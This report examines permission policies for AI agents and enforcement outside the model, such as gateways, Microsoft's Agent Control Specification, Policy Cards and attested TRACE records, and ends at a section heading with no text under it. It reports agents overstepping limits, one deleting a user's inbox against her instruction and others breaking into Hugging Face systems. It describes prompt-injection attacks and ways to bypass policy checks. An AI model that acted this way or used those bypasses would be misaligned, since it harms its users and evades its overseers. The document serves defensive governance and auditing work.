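# Machine-readable permission policies for AI agents as evidence for regulators, insurers and buyers

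## What an agent's permission policy is and how it is enforced

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it uses to carry out a task in several steps. A company might give an agent access to a mailbox and a customer database and ask it to answer the complaints that arrived overnight. The agent reads the messages, looks up the accounts, drafts replies and sends them, though nobody specified that sequence in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) bases its definition of an agent on the fact that the model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task. The same agent may therefore do the same task differently on different days.

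Organisations that run agents write permission policies, which are rules on what an agent may do and under what conditions. Increasingly, they keep these rules in a file that software checks before each action. The file is meant to control the agent, but it might also be useful to outsiders, such as a regulator investigating a complaint, an insurer setting a premium or a procurement officer comparing suppliers. How far they could rely on it depends on how the software enforces the rules.

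### From a request to an action

A language model only produces text. To act, it outputs a structured request, called a tool call, and ordinary software carries out the operation and returns the result (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common convention for connecting agents to tools, a tool call consists mainly of a tool's name and a set of arguments. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) is a call to a tool named `get_weather` for the weather in New York. To send an email, an agent would name a tool such as `send_email` and supply the recipients, subject and text.

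At this point, the email is only a few lines of data in a program, which can still block it. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. But Microsoft's *Securing MCP* (April 2026) points out that the protocol has no built-in point at which software checks a call against a policy before it runs, so whoever deploys the agent has to add one.

Deployers cannot always inspect a tool call before it runs. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished before the deployer's software receives any trace of them. The deployer can still switch such a tool on or off.

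### Why a prompt cannot stop an action

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what to avoid in the prompt, the text the model works from. Everything else the model reads goes into that text too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, because they predict the next fragment of text from all the text so far. An incoming email can therefore contain "forward this thread to the address below", and the model may act on it as though the company had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Kaptein and colleagues make the more general point that a prompt changes the probability of an action but contains no mechanism for preventing one.

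An agent can also lose its instructions without an attack. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw framework to suggest what to delete from her inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting anyway. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, reproduces Yue's explanation that the inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version that lacked her instruction. Her repeated messages telling the agent to stop had no effect. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue lost the entire inbox and had to run to the computer. A rule in separate software requiring her approval for each deletion would have survived the compaction, because it would not have been part of the conversation.

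How often safety instructions in a prompt fail depends heavily on the model and the attack. Microsoft, which publishes a toolkit for external checks, tested such instructions alone on 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and reported a violation rate of 26.67%. Its post does not name the model. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in a document that an agent had to summarise and email. Even with a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With a check outside the model, it sent them in none of five. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, which is small and by now old. A newer one would probably resist this attack more often, but without the outside check, keeping the plans secret would still depend entirely on the model's resistance.

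David C advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what the whole system can do. Those safeguards should be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same result.

### One check from start to finish

Take an email agent that may write only to addresses inside the company, an example that Microsoft uses to introduce its proposed shared format for agent policies, the Agent Control Specification. The company here is an invented one, Northgate. Its policy, in pseudo-code, might look like this:

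```
policy:           email-agent
version:          7
default:          deny

company_domains:  northgate.example

rule internal-mail-only
  allow  send_email
  when   every address in to, cc and bcc
         has its domain in company_domains
```

This is policy-as-code, which means writing rules in a formal language so that software can test, version and apply them. In practice a company would use a dedicated language such as Rego, the language of the open-source program Open Policy Agent. Suppose the agent proposes two calls.

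| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_email` | `send_email` |
| To | ana@northgate.example | ana@northgate.example |
| Bcc | none | lee@otherfirm.example |
| Subject | Minutes of Monday's meeting | Minutes of Monday's meeting |
| Verdict | allow | deny |

Before reaching the mail server, the first call goes to the enforcement point, software between the agent and its tools that holds the call until it has an answer. In practice this is a gateway or proxy, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Its position matters because a check on data access alone could not stop an agent from mailing a competitor a file it had read lawfully. The enforcement point passes the details to the policy engine, the program that compares a proposed action with the rules. The engine finds one address, whose domain is on the list, and returns its answer, or verdict,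 which here is "allow". The enforcement point then releases the call, and the mail server sends the message.

The second call is the same except that it adds Lee as a hidden recipient. Because otherfirm.example is not on the list, the only rule that could allow the call does not apply. The enforcement point therefore follows the policy's default and blocks the call, whether the agent added Lee by mistake or because of a planted instruction. It also returns the reason to the agent. Palumbo and colleagues' system gives this kind of feedback so that the agent can correct the call and continue its task.

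Many policies have a further verdict, escalate, which sends the call to a person. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) includes sample rules that require approval for email to external recipients outside a trusted list and escalate payments above a threshold. If Northgate changed its default from deny to escalate, an employee would see the second call and decide whether to allow it.

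Whatever the verdict, the software writes an entry in the decision log:

```
time:      2026-11-30 09:14:22
decision:  20417
call:      send_email, to ana@northgate.example,
           bcc lee@otherfirm.example
policy:    email-agent, version 7
verdict:   deny
```

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* contain much the same fields: the input, the result, the time, an identifier for the decision and the revision of the policy. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, also records the version of the rule behind each decision, and requires that the same input and policy version always produce the same decision. An auditor who has version 7 and the logged call can then rerun the comparison and check whether the result is deny.

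Kaptein and colleagues make the same demand in mathematical form. They write a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ), where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has taken so far, s the action it proposes next, and Σ a shared record of what other agents have done. The output is the probability that the action breaks the rule. Northgate's rule is a very simple case that uses only s and always outputs exactly 0 or 1. Kaptein and colleagues argue that identical inputs must give identical outputs, because otherwise nobody could verify an audit log. Some designs deliberately give up this consistency. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* combines fixed rules with a language model's assessment for actions such as destructive shell commands, so an auditor who reran such a check might get a different answer.

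### When the check holds

Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for their guarantee. The first is complete mediation, which means that every relevant action must pass through the check before it has any external effect. An agent that can write and run code might break this condition by writing its own program to send mail, a case that Kaptein and colleagues describe, and that mail would bypass Northgate's enforcement point. They also distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent itself calls the policy engine and can skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing through it. Vendors aim for enforced compliance by keeping the check out of the agent's code. AWS, for instance, promises that *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* will intercept every action that goes through Amazon's gateway, but the promise does not cover actions that take another path.

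The other condition is that the facts supplied to the engine must be accurate. Suppose staff@northgate.example is a mailing list that includes two outside contractors. The domain matches, so the engine allows the message. The message then leaves the company, and the log shows no violation.

### Reading a policy and comparing its versions

Northgate's rule is declarative. It states the condition under which an email may be sent, and the engine determines how to test that condition, whereas a conventional program would spell out each step. This makes a policy easier for a reviewer to read and lets software analyse the rules before deployment. Palumbo and colleagues note that with policies in Datalog, a declarative language from database research, one can check for contradictions between allow and deny rules, find redundant rules, and determine when a sensitive action would be allowed. The analysis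 is not always complete, and it cannot supply a condition that the policy's author forgot.

The policy is also versioned, which means that each change produces a new numbered edition and the old ones remain available. Software can then print the difference between any two:

```
- version:          7
+ version:          8
- company_domains:  northgate.example
+ company_domains:  northgate.example, otherfirm.example
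```

A reviewer can tell from these lines that the agent gained permission to write to everyone at Otherfirm, and can ask who approved that and why. Version 8 allows the second call, which version 7 denies. Comparing two versions of a prompt is much less informative, because the reviewer has to guess how the changed words affect the model. However, comparing policy files can still miss a change in permissions. If Northgate kept its list of domains in a separate directory, someone could add Otherfirm there without changing the policy file.

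### Four things an outsider might ask for

Suppose customer data has left Northgate by email and its insurer is deciding whether to pay. The insurer could begin with the rules, which are easy for Northgate to hand over. They show what Northgate meant to forbid, but not whether any enforcement point was using them when the data left.

For that, the insurer needs proof that the rules were in force, meaning that version 7 was loaded and every email had to pass through the enforcement point. This proof might come from an inspector who had examined the installation, or from a hardware attestation, which is a statement signed by a processor about which software was running on it. It is probably the hardest of the four to produce, because it has to cover the policy file and everything around it.

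The decision log covers individual calls, but Northgate keeps it, which weakens it as evidence. Open Policy Agent lets an operator mask sensitive fields, and the entry then lists which fields are missing. The operator can also drop whole entries by rule, and the software discards entries that arrive faster than a limit the operator can set. There are good reasons for these features, such as protecting passwords and reducing log volume, but they mean that a missing entry proves little. Microsoft's toolkit links log entries cryptographically, which should expose later tampering but cannot recover an entry that the software never wrote. No log covers an email that bypassed the enforcement point.

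Finally, the insurer could ask for the results of tests in which someone sends chosen calls to the system and records what happens. A good test of Northgate's policy would put an outside address in the bcc field. It would also try an address at northgate.example.otherfirm.example, which a carelessly written rule might accept because it contains the company's name. Test results apply only to the cases tried and the version running at the time.

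### Would a common format help?

Regulators, insurers and buyers would need to know which of these four they could rely on, and whether a common format would make any of them more useful. Parts of such a format exist. The AuthZEN Authorization API, final since January 2026, standardises the request that an enforcement point sends to a policy engine. It does not specify where the enforcement point sits, as Baran (2026) notes in *Authorizing MCP tool calls at the gateway or inside the proxy*, on the blog of Cerbos, an authorisation vendor. In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the standards agency NIST, is still collecting comments on the project it describes in *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the federal government's current term for AI).

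Supporters of a portable policy file, building on proposals such as Microsoft's, argue that one file that works across different agent software could give insiders and outsiders a shared audit record. Others reply that auditors need proof of what actually ran, and a policy file only states what was intended. Kaptein and colleagues see the danger in sequences of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a confidential database and then sending an email, which fixed rules on single calls miss. Some also expect that, under a shared format, organisations would produce the required file without changing how their agents behave.

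## The view that a portable policy file can be the shared audit record

Organisations often spread an agent's rules across contracts, risk registers, the prompt, and code that only its developers read. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) argues that the documents and the software then gradually stop matching, and that the organisation struggles to show a regulator which rules its agent had to follow. According to Microsoft, engineers face the same problem because each framework (the code library developers use to build an agent) has its own way of attaching safety checks. A company that uses three frameworks has to write the same rule three times, and its security team has no single place to review it.

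Mavračić and Microsoft both propose a file that software applies and outsiders can read. Mavračić's file includes more of what an auditor looks for, such as approvals, deadlines and references to the law, but Microsoft's is much closer to working software.

### What a Policy Card contains

The name "Policy Card" comes from model cards, the short documents in which developers describe how they tested a model and where it performs badly. A Policy Card instead contains rules for one deployed agent in one setting and jurisdiction. It is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and all ten of its sections are required.

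| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| `meta` | Name, version, owner and dates of validity |
| `scope` | The application, the people with a stake in it and the jurisdictions |
| `applicable_policies` | The laws, standards and internal policies behind the card |
| `controls` | Rules on what the agent may do, and exceptions to them |
| `obligations` | Things the system must always do, such as recording a customer's consent |
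| `monitoring` | What to log, how long to keep it, and which readings should raise an alarm |
| `kpis_thresholds` | Performance targets, and events that count as automatic failure |
| `change_management` | Who approves changes to the card, and how to reverse them |
| `assurance_mapping` | Labels linking the card to clauses in outside frameworks |
| `references` | Related documents, such as risk assessments |

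Each rule under `controls` has five parts: a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and an effect. The effect is allow, deny or require escalation. In Mavračić's example for a bank, the subject is the agent, the action is initiating a payment and the resource is the payment. The agent may go ahead if the customer has passed identity checks, the payee is familiar, nothing matches a sanctions list, the amount is at most 2,000, the risk score is below 0.70 and the customer's device has a trust score of at least 0.5. A higher risk score sends the payment to a supervisor, and a sanctions match blocks it. Northgate's email rule would fit the same form, with the list of company domains in the condition.

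Whoever writes an exception must name the approver, give a reason and state how long it lasts, as a number and a unit. In a healthcare example, a remote clinic can override a rule for 12 hours, provided the log contains the identifier of a two-person approval and a callback reference. An auditor could therefore see who suspended the rule, why, and when the suspension ended. However, the prescribed pattern for durations has no upper limit, so it would accept `99y`.

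A rule can also list the facts that the system must log whenever it applies the rule. For the bank, these include the identity-check status, the risk score and the number of any escalation. The log also includes the rule's unique identifier, so an auditor can trace a payment to the rule that allowed it and the facts behind the decision. The bank's card keeps these records for 90 days. A regulator who received a complaint four months after the payment would find no record of it, so the retention period matters as much as the list of fields. The healthcare card keeps its records for a year.

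### What the validator checks

Mavračić supplies a validator, a program that tests whether a card is complete and consistent. It rejects a card with a missing section or an unknown field. Identifiers and dates must have the right form, the card may not expire before it starts, and the system must keep its logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. Every effect must be one of the three permitted words. The evidence fields under `monitoring` must match those in the rules and obligations. The card also needs at least one event that counts as automatic failure and at least one label for each outside framework. A company can run the validator whenever it releases new software, so that a defective card stops the release.

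These checks catch an incomplete card but can miss one whose rules conflict or leave cases uncovered. Mavračić prints three rules from the bank's card. A payment of 500 to a familiar payee, where only the customer's location looks wrong, satisfies both the rule that allows payments and the rule that escalates them. A payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee, with nothing wrong, satisfies none of the three. Other rules in the full card may settle both cases, but none of the listed checks would detect the problem if those rules did not. Two companies could load the same valid card and treat the same payment differently.

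The published schema, which formally describes what a card may contain, also defines a condition only as text and does not require that a policy engine be able to evaluate it. Mavračić leaves the translation of cards into enforceable languages such as Rego to future work. For now, an engineer would probably have to write each rule again in a language that an engine can run, and the two versions could diverge, which is the problem Policy Cards are supposed to solve.

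### Links to standards and law

The `assurance_mapping` section refers to three frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary US guidance with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Mavračić also uses two parts of the EU AI Act. Annex IV lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Article 72 covers monitoring after a system reaches the market.

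Each label is a short code. The section with the agent's rules, for example, is labelled `MANAGE-1` and `MANAGE-3` for the NIST framework, `ISO42001-8` for the ISO standard and `EUAA-AnnexIV-3` for the EU Act. A regulator with a hundred cards could search them all for `EUAA-AnnexIV-3` to find the relevant rules, instead of reading a hundred differently organised documents. But the code only records the author's opinion that a section is relevant to a clause. The validator can confirm that the code is there, but somebody still has to judge whether the rules satisfy the clause.

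### What Mavračić tested

Mavračić wrote cards for the bank's payments agent, for an assistant that sorts patients by urgency, and for a military assistant that helps plan drone missions. The healthcare card never allows the assistant to diagnose or prescribe. The military card forbids the autonomous use of force and refers target designation to a person. All three cards pass the validator, which is decent evidence that one schema can hold rules from very different fields.

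The paper reports no results from a running agent. Its figures are targets, such as a violation rate of 0.01 over 30 days for the bank. Mavračić also describes a sensible procedure for turning a card into evidence, but reports no trial of it. Before deployment, the company would record the card's version and hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. During operation, software would apply the rules and log the required facts. An auditor would later replay the logged events against the card, and could also send invented cases, such as a burst of fraudulent payments, through a test system that uses the same card as the live one.

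Mavračić is also inconsistent about who applies the rules. In some passages a gateway outside the agent applies them, while in others the agent reads its own card and checks itself before acting. If the language model does the checking, the card is in effect a prompt, and a planted instruction could defeat it.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

In April 2026 Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package of controls for agents. According to Microsoft (2026), it attaches to extension points that the popular frameworks already have, so developers do not need to rewrite their agents. On 2 June Microsoft added the Agent Control Specification, or ACS. (Six days earlier the security company Zenity had launched an Agent Control Standard with the same initials, as Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* points out. Here ACS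 always means Microsoft's.)

ACS uses existing languages, mainly Rego and Cedar, for the rules. It standardises when the agent's software must request a verdict, what information the policy engine receives, which verdicts the engine can return and what the software must do with each.

Microsoft's own announcements disagreed about the first of these. Microsoft listed eight interception points in its technical launch post, while Microsoft's *Build agents you can trust across any framework with open evals* (2026), published the same day, listed five checkpoints. The current documentation, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, has eight:

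- when a session starts and when it ends
- when input arrives from a user or another system
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call
- before the final output leaves the agent.

The list is closed, so a company cannot add a ninth point. Northgate's email rule needs only the check before a tool call.

At each interception point, the host (the software that runs the agent) sends ACS a snapshot of the current situation. ACS uses this to build a standard input for the policy engine. The input identifies the interception point and contains the item under review, such as the addresses and text of an email. It also includes the snapshot, details of the tool, and any findings from other software, such as a classifier that looks for personal data. The policy engine needs the snapshot because the same action can be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. Microsoft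 gives the example of an agent with an access token for the chat service Slack. Posting a meeting summary with the token is fine, but the token becomes risky once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule can take that into account only if the host records the reading in the snapshot, because ACS stores nothing between checks and receives all its information from the host.

There are five possible verdicts. Allow, deny and escalate work as in Northgate's case. Warn lets the action proceed but records a warning. Transform changes the action before it happens, for instance by removing a tracking code from an email.

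When a check breaks down, ACS fails closed, meaning it denies the action. The log then contains a reason code reserved for errors, so an auditor can tell a malfunction from a denial under a rule. ACS also denies an escalated action if nobody has set up a way to approve it. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, a twenty-minute exercise with an email agent, the reader triggers an error by changing one line of the policy file to refer to a field that does not exist. The reader then runs the agent again and gets an error verdict instead of a sent email.

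### The email agent's manifest, line by line

The central file in ACS is the manifest, which says which rules apply to an agent and when the host must check them. Here is the manifest from Microsoft's launch example, with Northgate's names in it and a comment after each setting:

```
agent_control_specification_version: "0.3.1-beta"  # edition of the format
metadata:
  name: northgate-email             # a label for people to read
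policies:
  mail_rule:                        # our name for the rule
    type: rego                      # the language of the rule
    bundle: ./policy                # the folder where the rule is
    query: data.northgate.verdict   # the result to read from it
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:                    # check before a tool runs
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args # review the call's arguments
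    policy_target_kind: tool_args   # a description of that item
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name  # where to find the tool's name
    policy:
      id: mail_rule                 # apply the rule defined above
tools:
  send_email:                       # a tool that rules can refer to
    type: Tool                      # its category
    id: send_email                  # its identifier
    clearance: internal             # a label that rules can read
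```

The dollar sign stands for the snapshot. Suppose the agent proposes the email with Lee as a hidden recipient. The host pauses before running `send_email` and sends ACS a snapshot containing the call. ACS finds the entry under `pre_tool_call` and copies the call's arguments, including the bcc field, into the standard input. Open Policy Agent evaluates the rule in the folder `./policy` and returns "deny", so the host never runs `send_email`.

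An auditor who reads the manifest learns that `mail_rule` applies before every tool call, but not what it forbids. The rule is in a separate file in the folder, so the "one file" in the supporters' argument is at least two. An auditor could also easily misread the last line, `clearance: internal`, as a restriction to internal mail. It is only a label and has no effect unless the rule reads it.

The tutorial's rule allows everything by default and denies a message only when the address ends in `@example.net`. The reason code for a denial, `external_recipient_blocked`, suggests a ban on all outsiders, but an email to any other outside domain, or to an address at `mail.example.net`, would go through. This is a teaching example, and a company would presumably write a stricter rule. But the manifest would be the same with either rule, so an auditor always needs both the manifest and the rule file.

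The tutorial's rule also depends on the tool's name. It applies to `send_email`, so if a developer registers the same mail function under another name, the rule no longer matches and the default allows the message to be sent. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists this among the ways to bypass the toolkit's rules and recommends a strict mode that blocks every tool without an explicit permission.

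A manifest can also inherit settings from other manifests, including some at web addresses. Microsoft's toolkit combines these before any check, so the engine always works from one complete version. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* calls this version the resolved manifest, and it is the one an auditor should ask for.

### The same verdict in several programming languages

Portability is the main selling point of ACS, and Microsoft has partly demonstrated it. In the launch post, a Python program and a JavaScript program running on Node use the same manifest for the email agent, and both deny the email to an outsider. Microsoft also has tests confirming that its .NET and Rust versions return identical verdicts for the same snapshots. A company could therefore rewrite its agent in another language and keep its policy.

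The tests prove less about portability between organisations. Microsoft's versions are all wrappers around the same core Rust program and evaluate the same rule, so agreement between them mainly shows that the wrappers pass information along without altering it. The evidence would be much stronger if a second organisation built its own engine from the specification alone and got the same verdicts.

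Microsoft promises the same verdict for the same manifest and snapshot, as long as any outside software consulted returns the same findings. ACS lets a language model supply those findings, and a model may not return the same ones each time.

### Preview status, security limits and adoption

ACS is in public preview, and Microsoft warns that the manifest may change before general release. Some of the format has already changed. The launch post described four verdicts, with redaction as a separate effect that could accompany them. The current documentation no longer includes those effects and lists transform as a fifth verdict. Yet the manifests in both have the same version number, 0.3.1-beta. An insurer opening an old manifest in two years could not tell from that number which set of verdicts applied.

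Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as middleware within the application that does not isolate agents at the operating-system or hardware level. Runtime Guard, a vendor in the same market, quotes a note in the toolkit's documentation that the policy engine and the agents run in the same process. An attacker who gets an agent to run code inside that process might therefore be able to tamper with the policy checks.

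A simpler failure can happen without an attacker. If a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies, it allows everything, and Microsoft acknowledges that the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". The promise to fail closed doesn't apply here because it covers errors during a check, and an empty set of rules produces no error. The toolkit includes commands that check for missing policies, and Microsoft says it is working on a warning at startup.

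Adoption of ACS is hard to judge. KPMG, IBM and Zscaler endorsed it at launch or soon afterwards, as did the maker of the CrewAI framework and several monitoring companies. KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix had tried it in a private preview. Their statements are positive but contain no figures on actions blocked, failures or audits. Others have since built on the work. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* documents an add-on that uses the toolkit's rules to control tool calls in another agent framework.

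Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* turns an ACS policy file into firewall rules. The firewall is outside the agent's process, so an agent that evades its own checks still cannot reach a forbidden tool. One file can therefore configure two independent barriers, which is a good argument for a shared format. The firewall would probably not help with the hidden recipient at Otherfirm, though, because both of Northgate's emails go to the same mail server, and a firewall that controls connections would treat them alike.

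*Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, is more sceptical. Rubinlake counts 265 open issues in the project, finds that one maintainer does most of the work, and notes that Microsoft has not yet moved the project to an independent foundation as promised. It also finds no cited evidence of use in production. These problems don't make the design bad, but a regulator that adopted the format today would depend heavily on one company, and perhaps on one person there.

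### From a file to an audit

Supporters argue that if the software runs the same file that auditors read, the written policy cannot drift from the one enforced. They add that each change to the file leaves a trace, and that because the format is shared, an auditor can learn it once, then use it to rerun old decisions and compare suppliers. The two proposals have made different amounts of progress toward this.

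| Step in the argument | Policy Cards | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| The software runs what auditors read | Hoped for | Demonstrated, if auditors get the rules with the manifest |
| Changes are visible | Demonstrated for the card | Demonstrated for files under version control |
| Different software gives the same verdict | Hoped for | Demonstrated for languages that share one engine |
| Auditors can rerun past decisions | Hoped for | Possible by design, if the host keeps the inputs |
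| Buyers can compare suppliers | Hoped for | Hoped for |
| The file helps to show compliance with the law | Hoped for | Outside the specification |

ACS makes real progress on the first step. In the tutorial, the host runs the mail function only if the rule permits it, and changing the rule changes what happens. An ordinary written policy has no such connection to the agent. Whether auditors can read the file is a separate question. Mavračić expects compliance specialists to write the rules and engineers only to make sure that the system follows them. Rubinlake describes nearly the opposite for Microsoft's toolkit, where changing a policy means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result, so compliance and legal staff depend on engineers. Neither Mavračić nor Microsoft reports a trial in which auditors read such files and answered questions about them. Such a trial would be inexpensive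 and would provide better evidence than another endorsement from a partner.

Seeing changes is the least controversial part, because engineers routinely compare versions of text files. Knowing which files to compare is harder. In the toolkit's earlier rule format, set out in Microsoft's draft *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a company can put a general policy at the top of a directory and more specific ones below it. A lower file cannot replace a prohibition from above by reusing its name, but it can contain the line `inherit: false`, which drops every policy above it. An auditor who checked only the company-wide file would then see no change, even though its ban no longer applied to the part of the system covered by the lower file.

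To rerun a decision, an auditor needs its inputs as well as the rule. ACS makes this possible in principle, because the host supplies everything the engine needs at each check. But the records ACS produces by default leave out tool arguments, model output and personal data. For the email to Lee, they would show that `mail_rule` returned "deny" and why, but not the addresses. Northgate would have to store the full inputs separately, creating a second archive of its correspondence, so the auditor's wish to check decisions conflicts with privacy. Microsoft's draft *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* provides for reconstructing decisions within the toolkit's wider audit system. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only the verdict. Microsoft says its audit trail records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but doesn't verify what happened next, so the log might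 show a permitted email that the mail server never delivered.

Microsoft released ASSERT alongside ACS to test whether a policy works. The program generates test scenarios for an agent from an organisation's written requirements. A developer runs the tests, adds controls where the agent fails, and runs the tests again. An auditor could ask for both sets of results and the manifest that changed in between. That would be more persuasive than a manifest alone, because it would link a particular control to a measured improvement. Microsoft describes this cycle, but its launch announcement gives no before-and-after figures for any agent. ASSERT also uses a language model as a judge, so part of the evidence would depend on that model's judgement.

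Using policy files to compare suppliers is still mostly a hope. A procurement officer who asked three suppliers for their resolved manifests and rules could quickly see whether each one checks tool calls before they run, what happens when no rule applies, and who approves escalations. These answers are useful and would be in the same place each time. More detailed comparisons are harder. ACS lets companies choose their own tool names and attach almost any label to a tool, so one supplier's `internal` may not mean the same as another's. Policy Cards have the same weakness. Two banks can both escalate payments at a risk score of 0.70 while calculating the score in completely different ways.

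The link to the law is weakest in ACS. Its manifest has no section for legal references, although a company could put some in the free-form metadata, and Microsoft says the toolkit is not a "turnkey compliance solution". Mavračić hopes that regulators will accept Policy Cards as a reference format for technical documentation, but lists their acceptance as a future task. Microsoft has since made runtime policies part of a larger governance architecture, which it outlined in August. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) summarises its four functions (policy, control, visibility and proof). A manifest supplies only the policy, so an organisation needs something more to supply the proof.

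## The view that auditors need proof of what ran

Suppose Northgate's insurer asks for the email agent's policy and receives version 7, which blocks mail to Otherfirm. The live system may be running version 8, which allows it. Northgate may have sent the old file on purpose, or an engineer may have loaded the new one without telling compliance. The insurer cannot tell from the file which version is running. This is true whether the file is a Policy Card, a manifest in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification or a page of plain English.

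AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the documentation of an open-source gateway for tool calls, explains why ordinary checks on the server do not prove what ran either. An administrator can swap the policy after it is approved, and also controls the operating system that runs any program meant to detect the swap. Malicious code in the policy engine can change a "deny" to an "allow" in memory. Whoever holds the key that signs the log can later write a new log in which every signature is valid.

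OPAQUE, which sells security products based on protected hardware, made a similar argument in August 2026, after OpenAI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face during a security evaluation. It argued that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). OPAQUE has a commercial interest in this argument, but an insurer holding version 7 still could not use it to prove which controls stayed in force.

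### From a policy file to a signed record

The proposed remedy uses a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a sealed area that some modern processors provide. The processor keeps the programs and data inside it encrypted in memory, so that the machine's administrator can neither read nor alter them. It can also sign a statement of which code is running there, and anyone can check that signature against keys published by the chip maker. AgenTrust's gateway, cMCP, puts the policy check inside a TEE. For Northgate's email agent, the procedure would run like this:

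1. Northgate and the insurer agree on version 7, and each computes its hash.
2. The gateway starts inside the TEE. Before it accepts any tool call, it hashes its own code, the policy and its settings.
3. The processor signs a hardware attestation that covers these hashes. If Northgate loads version 8 later, the gateway needs a new attestation, with a different policy hash.
4. The agent proposes the email with Lee as a hidden recipient. The policy engine, also inside the TEE, returns "deny", and the gateway adds the decision to its log. Each log entry depends on the hash of the one before, so deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain.
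5. When the session ends, the gateway signs a record containing the policy hash and the hash of the last log entry. The signing key never leaves the TEE.
6. The insurer checks the chip maker's signature, the gateway's signature and the chain of log entries, and compares the policy hash with its own.

The insurer can do all this offline, without relying on Northgate's word. By default, the insurer gets one signed record per session, though Northgate could configure the gateway to sign a record for every call.

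The insurer still needs the policy file, because it can't read the rules from a hash. To rerun a decision, it would also need the email's details from Northgate, because the entries, like the default ACS records, list only the tool, the class of data and the decision.

### TRACE

On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on a draft standard for such records called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and then contributed it to the foundation. Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity* reports that Imran Siddique created Microsoft's toolkit while working there, then joined OPAQUE and led the development of cMCP.

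A TRACE record binds together the hardware, the software, the policy, the sensitivity of the data and the tools used. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for a payments agent. Shortened, and with Northgate's details, it would look like this:

```
subject:           northgate/email-agent/production
model:             provider, name, version, hash of the weights
runtime:           amd-sev-snp, hash of the measured software
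policy:            hash b2c3..., version 7, mode "enforce"
data_class:        confidential
tool_transcript:   hash d4e5..., 3 calls
build_provenance:  who built the software, and how
appraisal:         "affirming", with the name of the verifier
transparency:      address of the entry in a public register
```

Most of these lines come from existing standards, of which the Linux Foundation lists six.

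| Standard | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| RATS | The roles in an attestation: who produces it, who checks it and who relies on the result |
| EAT | The signed envelope that holds the record |
| SLSA | Evidence of how somebody built the software |
| SCITT | A public register to which entries can only be added |
| SPIFFE | An identity for the running program |
| EAR | A standard form for the verifier's conclusion |

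An auditor should check that the record says "enforce", because the cMCP gateway has two other modes. In advisory mode it logs a denial but lets the call through, and in silent mode it neither logs nor blocks anything. A record from a gateway in advisory mode can pass every cryptographic check even though Lee received the email. The sample configuration in AgenTrust's quick-start guide uses advisory mode, to make first trials easier. The auditor should also check the `runtime` line, because the gateway can run on an ordinary computer, where it signs its records without hardware proof.

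The `appraisal` line raises the question of who does the checking. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, proposes that anyone should be able to produce the evidence freely, while commercial authorities vouch for it, as certificate authorities do for websites. He concedes that this could bring back the concentration an open format is meant to avoid, and that the largest implementer could shape the format to suit its own needs. OPAQUE, which already sells a platform that issues such receipts, would be an obvious candidate to become both a commercial authority and the largest implementer.

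TRACE is still immature. In June AgenTrust labelled it "Draft v0.1" and warned of breaking changes, and the gateway's newer documentation already uses version 0.2. By late July the project had verified genuine attestations from an AMD machine on Microsoft's cloud and an Intel machine on Google's, but none from TPMs, simpler security chips that the gateway also supports. Poireault reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, but automated build systems download such packages repeatedly, so the number of organisations using it could be far smaller. A regulator could reasonably pilot TRACE today, but it would be premature to write it into a rule.

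### Omega and the cost of attestation

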